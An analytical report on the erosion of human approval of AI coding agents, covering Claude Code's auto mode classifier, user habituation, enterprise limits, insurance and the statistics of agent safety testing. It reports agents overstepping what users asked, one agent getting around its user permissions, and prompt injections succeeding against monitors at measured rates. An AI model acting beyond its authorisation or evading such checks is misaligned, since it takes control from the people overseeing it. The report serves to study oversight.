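Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything. But people often reject a plan because they would prefer a different one, and they rarely care how the agent runs a test.

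For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed just over 100. Of the survey respondents, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so actual habits are probably worse. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the survey, 56% said they would never give an agent full administrator rights, but someone who approves by default could grant them without noticing.

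Review records show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents had submitted to public projects in 2025. They approved 28% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Over the same months, approval of human-written changes fell. The agents were also improving, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved. Yu and colleagues think habit is a better explanation for the fall in comments than improvement in the agents, though a reviewer might sensibly spend less time on more reliable code.

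Many approval prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, observes that prompts show commands but not their effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Claude Code users also changed their settings to see fewer prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely.

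### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic had described the start of this shift in February in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which drew on two kinds of data. In Claude Code, the researchers could follow a whole session and see when the agent stopped or the user stepped in. They also sampled 998,481 tool calls from thousands of customers on the public API. This sample covered a much wider range of uses, but they couldn't link one call to the next. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the material instead of reading it themselves, so many of the results depend on Claude's judgement.

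People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of them, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts.) Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

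That is plausible, and it means that a rise in auto-approval isn't simply a loss of oversight. But the two kinds of supervision protect against different things. An approval prompt can stop a deletion before it happens, whereas an interruption may come too late. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These are mostly ways of steering the work. The comparison is also between different people. It covers only accounts opened after mid-September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was averaging about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted more autonomy from the start.

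Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic presents these pauses as an important form of oversight. But its current documentation, *Permission modes*, says the setting that has since become the default "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions". Users who stop approving each step therefore also lose some of the pauses that might have made up for the missing approvals.

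The API results were more reassuring. About 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. In a million calls, 0.8% is still about 8,000 irreversible actions, such as emails to customers. A person seemed to be involved in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the averages may not hold as agents spread to work that is harder to test and reverse.

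### What deployment overhang means

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length in Claude Code, exceeded by only one turn in a thousand, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the number of times people stepped in per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

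The rise in long turns was smooth, without a jump at each new model. Anthropic takes this as a sign that autonomy doesn't depend only on capability, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them, a gap it calls a deployment overhang. The smooth rise is evidence against the idea that people withdraw supervision as soon as a model improves. Capability could still explain the rise if users take months to discover what a new model can do, because sudden improvements would then produce a smooth curve.

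Anthropic compares the 45-minute turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours. It acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable, because a time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. More importantly, neither figure measures what happens when the agent fails.

A company can give an agent much less autonomy than it can handle and still give it more than the safety evidence supports. Suppose an agent could complete a five-hour clean-up of a customer database half the time, but a company lets it work for only 40 minutes before someone checks in. If the agent has permission to delete records, and nobody has measured how often it deletes the wrong ones, even 40 minutes is more than the evidence supports. The gap between what the agent can do and what it is allowed to do therefore doesn't show that the company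 can safely let it work longer.

### From an optional check to the default

On March 24, 2026, Anthropic introduced "auto mode" as an alternative to prompting users or letting them skip the prompts. A second model reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review, since the user can usually undo them. For almost everything else, the reviewing model compares the user's request with the agent's planned action and decides whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to go back to the user. Auto mode also suspends the broad rules that users had written to avoid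 prompts, because those rules would let the most dangerous commands run without review.

Anthropic reported that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions. In a separate test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the check missed nine, or 17%. With so small a sample, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote that the check was a substantial improvement for anyone who had been skipping permissions, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

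In August, Anthropic gave auto mode to both groups. From August 14, it was the default for new sessions on individual and small-team plans, although people who had chosen another default could keep their choice. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a guide checked against the software, found on November 12 that interactive sessions on every plan now started in auto mode. Automated runs and sessions set up for American health-privacy rules still start with manual approval, and administrators can switch auto mode off.

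### How people compared with the automated check

Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, knowing that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. They also put the same commands to the automated check. People stopped 13.6% of them and the check stopped 89%:

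| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person allowed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a person and the check both had to approve each command, they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. Adding the person would have made almost no difference, because people caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands the check missed. People also got worse as prompts piled up, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check remained equally good throughout.

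The gap may be smaller in ordinary work. Anthropic designed the study and had a product to promote. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose by approving a command that would have deleted someone's files. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so they should have been easier for the check to catch than the overeager actions in the March test, which looked like reasonable ways to do what the user had asked. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated might be more careful than usual.

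People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these overreaches. The prompts described each action in plain language and were too few to tire people, so 60% may be closer to what human review can achieve under good conditions.

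For another group in the same experiment, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the user. It correctly referred all seven unrequested actions, but people then blocked only 54% of them. When an automated check refers hard cases to the user, the outcome still depends on the user's decision. Claude Code's check mostly avoids this by blocking the action and making the agent find another way.

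Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This difference may not mean that auto mode is safer. The data covers only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use it, and they chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the systems flagged one manual session in 1,000 but three auto-mode sessions in 1,000, flagged sessions with such actions would be slightly more common in auto mode, at 7.2 in every 100,000 sessions compared with 6.3.

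Anthropic also brought in outside testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks testing the check with simulated attacks, and Anthropic used the results to cut the check's miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. Another firm tested resistance to prompt injection. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that an automated check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he noted that Anthropic's check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about attacks.

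### When a company asks for twice the output

Claude Code's prompts became a weaker check because individual users found them tedious. At a business software company, the pressure came from management. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's completed code changes within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026. Active developers went from submitting 21 changes a month to 44 over ten months. The announcement itself had little effect. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept climbing as they used it more.

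Reviewers couldn't keep up, because the number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, and since the total had tripled, the number of such changes grew roughly ninefold. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that got an automated review rose from 19% to 84%, and late in the period the company began to let some changes through with automated approval alone.

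The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that quality didn't collapse, and it fits the idea that much of the old review wasn't catching anything important. But developers mostly reverse mistakes that someone notices soon and that are easy to undo. He and colleagues warn that counting reversals would miss many defects and outages, as well as code that becomes harder to maintain. The company also had generous budgets and many new projects, so other companies might do worse.

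Human review has also become thinner at other organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024. For other changes, the figure was 46%, so reviewers may be short of time in general as well as too trusting of AI.

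### Did pressure override safety or improve it?

Product demand pushed agents into use before they were shown to be safe, and later led to a new safety check. Users stopped reviewing approval requests carefully long before anyone showed that their agents could run safely without human approval. Anthropic built auto mode because users wouldn't put up with manual approval, even though it looked safer. By the summer of 2026, users without auto mode were often approving actions out of habit or running agents with no checks at all. For someone who had been running Claude Code with permissions off, a check that stops 89% of dangerous commands, or even 70%, is a large gain in safety.

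Whether the new default makes people safer overall also depends on how much more they let the agent do. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. In the tester experiment, people let through 86% of dangerous commands and the check let through 11%, so the agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before more got through than under human approval. If the check lets through 17%, as in the March test, and people would let through 40%, as in Yan's experiment, the agent would have to attempt only about 2.4 times as many. A user who now leaves several agents running overnight could reach that fairly easily.

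Anthropic's evidence also shows that the check is probably better than an average user clicking through prompts, a standard that had become very low. It doesn't show that the agent is ready to run without approval. That would require knowing how often serious failures still occur in the systems people connect to Claude Code, and whether people can recover from them. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but the default also applies to users who never read that recommendation.

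Anthropic may not have had to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer. Michael and Roesner (2026) found in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that commercial agents often offer only these two options, although researchers have proposed many systems that would enforce fixed limits with less work for the user. Fewer prompts, written in plain language and saved for consequential actions, might also have kept people's attention. Demand for fewer interruptions explains why the old prompts had to be replaced, but not why Anthropic replaced them with an automated reviewer.

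This is also a case of a provider responding to the users of its own product. No outside developer threatened to take its business elsewhere, so this case supports the explanation that providers create much of the push themselves by selling agents. Anthropic had commercial reasons to act, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. According to Willison, Anthropic staff told him in July that almost everyone at the company already used auto mode. But users had been switching off the prompts for months before Anthropic changed the default, and its own figures on their habits were central to its case for the change.

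Willison would prefer to keep agents away from any data or tools they could use to do serious harm. That would protect users even when they approve everything or the automated check makes a mistake. But it would also rule out some of the tasks that people most want agents to do.

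## Where business customers hold autonomy back

Many companies have accepted the trade-off that Willison describes, and keep agents away from tools that could do serious harm. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a team whose agent investigates faults in live systems, writes bug reports and proposes fixes. The agent has read-only access, so engineers have to make the fixes themselves. Choices like this are the strongest evidence against the claim that demand brings autonomy into use too soon, because the company paying for the agent has deliberately limited its autonomy.

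### How companies ran agents in 2025

Pan and colleagues gathered their data between April and November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in full use and six running pilots. They also surveyed people who build agents, from July 28 to October 29, and received 306 responses. Only 86 of these concerned an agent in production or a pilot, and the main survey findings come from that group. Every question was optional, so most of the figures rest on even fewer answers:

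| Finding | Share | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| The agent takes fewer than five steps | 47% | The same 60 |
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Another model checks the output | 52% | The same 31 |
| "Core technical performance", which includes reliability, is the biggest challenge | 38% | 29 survey answers |
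| The agent follows a workflow that developers set in advance | 80% | 20 interviews |
| The team evaluates the agent without a benchmark | 75% | 20 interviews |

These samples are small. Even if the 60 people who answered the question about steps were a random sample, the true share could be from 56% to 80%. The 38% who put technical performance first are 11 people, and that category also includes speed and the ability to serve more users. The paper's summary describes 74% of agents as depending primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure shows only how many used human evaluation.

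The limits are clearer from the interviews than from the survey. One healthcare agent helps staff get an insurer's approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each stage but can't change the order. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without a fixed plan, and that agent worked in a sandbox where its output had to pass automated tests. Teams said they limited the number of steps partly because they couldn't predict how an agent would plan a complex task.

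Teams also chose users who could catch mistakes. Employees were the main users of 52% of the agents in the survey, and interviewees said they often started with colleagues because errors did less damage inside the company and an expert was nearby.

A July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders found similar caution. Fortune (2025) reports that 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised or less important work. The survey's sponsors, Amazon Web Services and the automation company Workato, sell to companies that build agents, so they had little reason to exaggerate their customers' doubts.

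Buyers may have limited autonomy because the agents weren't good enough, rather than because they dislike autonomy itself. If so, the limits should loosen as models improve. The leading models at the time of the interviews included Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are now far behind. Pan and colleagues think human involvement may last as a deliberate design choice, but their sample can't show whether it will. They found many participants through their own professional networks and looked for agents that were already serving users, so they would mostly have missed companies that gave an agent too much freedom and then withdrew the agent.

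A limit of ten steps also offers less protection than it seems to. An agent can delete a database in one step, and the person who intervenes after the tenth may approve whatever comes next, as many Claude Code users did.

### Did buyers become more cautious in 2026?

In June, July and August 2026, the technology publication VentureBeat asked businesses whether they let changes that pass automated tests go live without human review, or were building systems to do so within a year. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that among companies with autonomous agents, the share answering yes fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

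| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Allow unreviewed changes or are building towards them | 66% | 75% of those with autonomous agents | 56% of those with autonomous agents |
| Had an agent or AI feature pass internal tests and then fail customers | 50% | 49% | 61% of those that test before release |
| Fully trust automated evaluation | 5% | 13% | Not reported |

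The June figures come from VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), and most of the July ones come from Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a consultancy's summary of VentureBeat's results. The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because the June figure of 66% seems to include companies without autonomous agents. The August equivalent for all respondents is 47%. On either basis, support for unreviewed changes was lower in August.

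With samples this size, chance alone could move the result by about 12 percentage points, so the 19-point fall is probably more than noise. But the respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and each month's group was different. The share of companies committed to human review is unlikely to have really doubled in a month. The larger share of senior buyers in the August sample doesn't explain the fall, because support among them dropped even further, from 88% to 61%. Some other difference between the two groups could still explain part of it.

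The surveys are better evidence that buyers are divided. In August, 32% of companies with autonomous agents already let some changes go live without review, and another 24% were working towards it. Those already doing so limited it to specific low-risk agents or changes, which may be reasonable if mistakes are easy to reverse. But half of the June sample had released an agent or AI feature that passed internal tests and then failed customers, and a quarter had done so more than once. A company that removes human review after such a failure is relying on tests it has good reason to doubt.

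This caution may also be temporary. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of the business leaders surveyed expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. Many buyers may therefore be delaying autonomy rather than rejecting it, and the deployment overhang could shrink quickly once they feel confident.

### What makes a buyer hold back

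At a large company, the person who wants an agent usually can't connect it to important systems without approval. Security staff may first ask what it can read, what it can change and what an attacker could do with it, and they can refuse access. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed wrote their own harnesses because company policy banned certain outside software. Six of the 20 teams made their agents read-only, and others used sandboxes or put an extra layer of software between the agent and live systems. One team gave its agent the user's permissions, but found that it could sometimes get around them when tools or documents had conflicting settings.

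Security review is a weaker check if reviewers mainly worry about changes to data. A read-only agent can't corrupt a customer database, but prompt injection might still make it reveal the contents. Pan and colleagues found that 69% of agents retrieved confidential or sensitive information, and that the teams they interviewed prioritized output quality over security.

A buyer can also use its contract with the vendor to require approval before the agent changes a record, advance notice of a new model, or a higher limit on what the vendor pays after an accident. In the earlier example, an agent that costs $12,000 a year does $100,000 of damage. Raising the limit from one year's fees to five would increase the vendor's share of that loss from 12% to 60%, enough to make human review worth paying for.

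There is less evidence that buyers use contracts this way. The healthcare team had an agreement that stopped its model provider from training on patient data, which protects privacy but has no effect on how freely the agent acts. *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, a guide from the large insurer Chubb, advises companies to examine their AI vendors more closely and strengthen their contracts before renewing their insurance. This suggests many contracts are still weak, and small buyers often have to accept a vendor's standard terms.

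Companies in regulated industries may have to explain their decisions to an authority, which is harder if no person made them. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, gives two examples of people keeping the final say. At Duke Energy, an American utility, agents coordinate simulations for planning the power grid, and engineers review the results and decide what to do. DBS Bank, in Singapore, uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, but staff remain responsible for the final analysis. Lorica warns that most published accounts come from vendors or the companies themselves. It's also unclear whether regulation is why these companies keep people in charge, since a bank would want to check a large loan even if no rule required it.

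Regulation hasn't kept agents out of these industries. Finance and banking accounted for 44% of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey, although an agent could count towards several industries. Regulation seems to affect what agents may decide more than whether companies use them.

The most direct reason for caution is that the buyer may pay for the agent's mistakes. Ford learned something similar from automated quality checks, which aren't agents but raise the same question about removing people. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Ford had let go of veteran engineers who used to do this work, then put 350 experienced engineers back on quality in June 2026 after the automated systems fell short. Manufacturers pay for warranty repairs, so poor checking eventually costs them money.

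But losses don't always make companies more careful. Renascence reports that in VentureBeat's July survey, companies whose agents had already failed customers were moving faster than other companies to remove human review. The failures needn't have caused this, because companies that use agents heavily may have both more failures and more to gain from automation. The failures may also have cost the companies little money, even if they were unpleasant for customers.

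### Does insurance discourage autonomy?

Insurance can weaken a company's reasons for caution by paying for its losses. Suppose an unsupervised agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, an average of $50,000 a year. A reviewer who costs $30,000 a year and prevents nine in ten of these losses would save $45,000 a year on average. Hiring the reviewer would leave an uninsured company $15,000 a year better off on average, but a fully insured company would be $30,000 worse off unless its insurer charged less for supervised agents or refused to cover unsupervised ones.

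Insurers have begun to leave some of this risk with the businesses they cover. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many insurers use, introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. The other two exclude parts of that list or apply to a company's products and completed work. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition of generative AI that covers any trained system able to create text, images or code, so it would include the models behind most agents.

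These exclusions probably matter little for an agent that deletes customer records, because general liability policies usually don't treat electronic data as property. Cyber insurance or a technology company's cover for professional errors is more likely to apply to such a loss. According to the law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, cyber policies remain the most stable source of cover for AI risks. Some insurers are narrowing professional cover, while others are adding explicit protection for AI. The harshest exclusions are in policies that protect a company's managers, where several insurers now refuse claims arising from any use of AI.

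It is also unclear how many policies contain the new exclusions. Insurance Journal reported in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them, but a Verisk executive who helped write them didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that insurers often file broader exclusions than they plan to use immediately. Insurers have a commercial reason to hold back, since a policy that excludes AI is less attractive to a business that uses it widely. Insurers competing for customers therefore face some of the same pressure as agent developers.

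An insurer could influence autonomy more directly by making human approval a condition of cover. Ropes & Gray says some insurers already require customers to disclose how they use and govern AI. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* quotes an expert who has started to see insurers look for human involvement, but he couldn't confirm that AI governance was a standard or decisive test. TPI Media Group reports that some insurers have begun to cover agents' mistakes. This could make companies more willing to let agents run alone. Phil Dawson of Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, told TPI that the purpose of advanced AI is largely to replace human oversight. For now, insurance gives businesses a reason to find out who would pay for an accident, but there's little sign that it limits autonomy across the market.

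### Who can avoid these limits

A hobbyist who installs OpenClaw has no security department, contract negotiator or regulator to satisfy. A small startup may have none of these either, and if it has little money, it has less to lose in a lawsuit. But a startup that sells an agent to banks has to pass their security reviews, so it can't be much less careful than they are. One that sells to individuals may never face such a review.

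Agents plausibly gain autonomy fastest among these users. OpenClaw's popularity points that way, as does Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default on individual and small-team plans first, although it later extended this to every plan. But *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* reports that in VentureBeat's June survey, 70% of companies with at least 2,500 employees allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them, compared with 64% of smaller ones. That six-point gap could easily be chance in a sample of 157. The survey also excluded companies with fewer than 100 employees, which left out most startups. Nobody seems to have compared how much autonomy tiny and large companies give agents for the same kind of work.

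Even at a cautious company, employees can bypass limits by using unapproved tools. They save time, while the employer pays for most of the damage if something goes wrong. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) cites an IBM report that puts the average cost of a breach involving unapproved AI at $5.39 million. That figure doesn't separate agents from chatbots, and an employee can leak a document by pasting it into either.

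A company's ban on all agents could backfire. If a tenth of its salespeople secretly install one anyway, its security staff can't limit those agents' permissions or check what they have done. The company might be safer offering everyone an approved agent that could draft changes to customer records but not save them, provided it was useful enough for people to stop using their own.

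## What safety evaluations test and what they leave out

Security staff deciding whether to approve an agent can start with a system card, a provider's published safety report on a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. It came out on September 1, the same day the model became available in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. A company that wants to use the model in Cursor has to work out how much of Anthropic's evidence applies there.

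### A model's tests and a product built on it

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 for misuse by giving it Claude Code's standard tools and 61 malicious requests, such as requests to write malware, ten times each. The model refused 90% of the time. It also refused 86% of 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer. Most of the other agent tests measured resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic ran most of the system card's evaluations itself, but METR and other outside organisations also tested the model.

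Cursor has its own harness and describes three modes for running tools. In Auto-review, terminal commands run in a sandbox when possible, and an automated check reviews riskier calls. In Allowlist, actions on the user's list run without approval or an automated check. Run Everything has no sandbox or check, and is for people who "accept the risk and want zero prompts". Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation, recorded Auto-review as the default in June. But Cursor tells users on its security page that terminal commands need their approval by default.

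| | What Anthropic tested | What a Cursor user runs | Does this weaken the inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Fable 5.1, with an older model answering some flagged requests | Fable 5.1, with a fallback that depends on settings | Yes, if the fallback differs |
| Harness | Claude Code, Claude Cowork and outside testers' environments | Cursor's own | Yes |
| Tools | Standard tools and simulated services | A terminal, the web and any MCP servers the user connects | Yes, especially with unusual tools |
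| Permissions | Some tests without product safeguards, others with Anthropic's | Cursor's sandbox and check, or neither | Yes, most of all in Run Everything |
| Task length | Number of attempts given, but rarely their duration | Anything from one edit to hours of work | Yes, for long tasks |

The difference in permissions could matter a great deal. In Anthropic's hardest coding test, prompt injection succeeded in 57% of attempts without the company's injection detectors and 13% with them. Neither figure applies to Cursor, whose own check could be better or worse than Anthropic's detectors. Cursor also lets the agent read files outside the project without asking by default, so a successful attack might reach more than the project's code.

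Fable 5.1 doesn't always answer requests itself. If a classifier flags a request as related to hacking, Anthropic's products can pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. That happened to about 64% of requests in the hardest coding test, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. Going by these figures, nearly nine in ten attempts handled by the older model succeeded. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but it received only requests the classifier hadn't flagged. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which covers the November successor, tells API customers to configure this fallback themselves, so a developer's settings can determine which model handles an attacker's request.

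Some protection carries over to other companies' products. GitHub (2026) requires data retention by default for Fable 5.1 in its Copilot coding assistant so that Anthropic's safety classifiers can work. The model may also be safer in Cursor with the sandbox on than it was in tests without safeguards, but someone would have to test Cursor to find out. Cursor's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5.1*, gave the model's score on Cursor's coding benchmark (73.4%) and praised its ability to finish difficult tasks, but included no safety results.

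### What developers disclose about their agents

Developers commonly publish no safety results for their agents. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined what developers had made public about 30 agents by the end of 2025. They started with 95 candidates and kept those that could pursue a complex goal with little supervision, change things in their environment and handle varied tasks. Each agent also had to be usable by the public without programming skills and important by some measure, such as 10,000 searches, 20,000 GitHub stars or a developer worth at least $1 billion. This left 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms. The Index leaves out agents that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot.

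Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, each covering particular topics across all 30. A second person reviewed every entry. The companies had four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The researchers relied on public information and ran no safety tests themselves.

The 2025 AI Agent Index found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents it covered, and no information about third-party testing for 23. The gaps were largest for enterprise platforms, which had no public information in 66% of the safety fields, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. Only four products, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, had system cards about the agent itself.

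However, a company may have run safety evaluations that it didn't disclose. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" only when they had confirmed that something didn't exist. A company may keep its results private because they would help attackers, because they are embarrassing or because nobody has asked for them.

Companies' choices about what to publish still give some evidence about the market. Companies had published capability benchmarks for nine agents, often without safety results. Vendors of enterprise platforms more often published certificates for security and data protection, which corporate buyers commonly request. HubSpot, a maker of sales and marketing software, held several such certificates for its Breeze agents, which can run without approval when an event triggers them. It also named a firm that had tested its security,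 but gave no methods or results. If buyers insisted on seeing how often an agent makes harmful mistakes, vendors with good results would have a reason to publish them.

The leading AI companies and the enterprise platforms also mean different things by safety. The AI companies' reports concentrate on catastrophic risks, misuse and how the model behaves, while the platforms concentrate on compliance and protecting data. An agent that moves a customer's renewal date to the wrong month could pass both kinds of assessment. The platform can't foresee every customer's set-up, and the customer can't inspect the model, so each has a reason to think the other is better placed to test for such errors.

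### Why agents are harder to test than chatbots

To test an agent, a tester needs a realistic copy of the systems the agent will change and has to check what state it leaves them in, whereas a chatbot's answer can be judged by reading it. The number of possible runs also grows very quickly with the number of steps. An agent with three reasonable choices at each of 20 steps could take about 3.5 billion paths. An early choice may also cause trouble only much later in the run.

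Providers are also selling agents for longer tasks. AWS (2026) advertised Fable 5.1 for "high-stakes work that runs for hours". Anthropic promotes Fable 5.2 for work that lasts days, and reports that in its own tests the model started and directed more than a thousand subagents. METR's time horizons don't measure safety. A safety test of a two-day run would have to look for harm throughout the run.

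Tools and models also keep changing. An administrator who can turn each of 20 tools on or off could create more than a million configurations. Many would behave alike, but a tester can't know in advance which combinations are dangerous. For example, a tool that reads customer records and one that posts to a public website could each be fairly safe until someone turns on both.

A new model is not always safer in every respect, so a developer who switches models can't assume that the old safety results still hold. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1. In agent tests without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model Anthropic compared, but it also refused malicious requests least often. OpenAI, by contrast, found that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests to agents more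 safely than its predecessor.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

Even if nothing changed, it would take a lot of testing to rule out rare failures. If an agent fails at a rate p and runs are independent, its chance of completing n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/n:

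| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 100,000 tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

An agent that fails 1% of the time would still complete 300 test runs without a failure about one time in 20. A developer who sees 300 clean runs can therefore be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. If one run fails, reaching the same conclusion takes about 470 runs. Ruling out, with the same confidence, a disaster that happens more than once in 10,000 tasks would take 30,000 clean runs. At 15 minutes per run, checking them would take one person 7,500 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Software can check runs much faster, but it only detects the failures that someone has programmed it to look for.

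Repeated runs of the same test provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's web browsing in 110 environments that contained prompt injections, with ten attempts in each. With auto mode on, none of the 1,100 attacks succeeded, which gives an upper bound of 0.27% if the attempts were independent. But without safeguards, 29 attacks succeeded, all in just ten environments. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, those successes would have been spread over about 26 environments. If attempts in the same environment tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to that from 110 independent tests than from 1,100, and the bound is nearer 2.7%. Both figures are rates per attack, and most web pages don't contain one, so the risk in an ordinary browsing session would be much lower.

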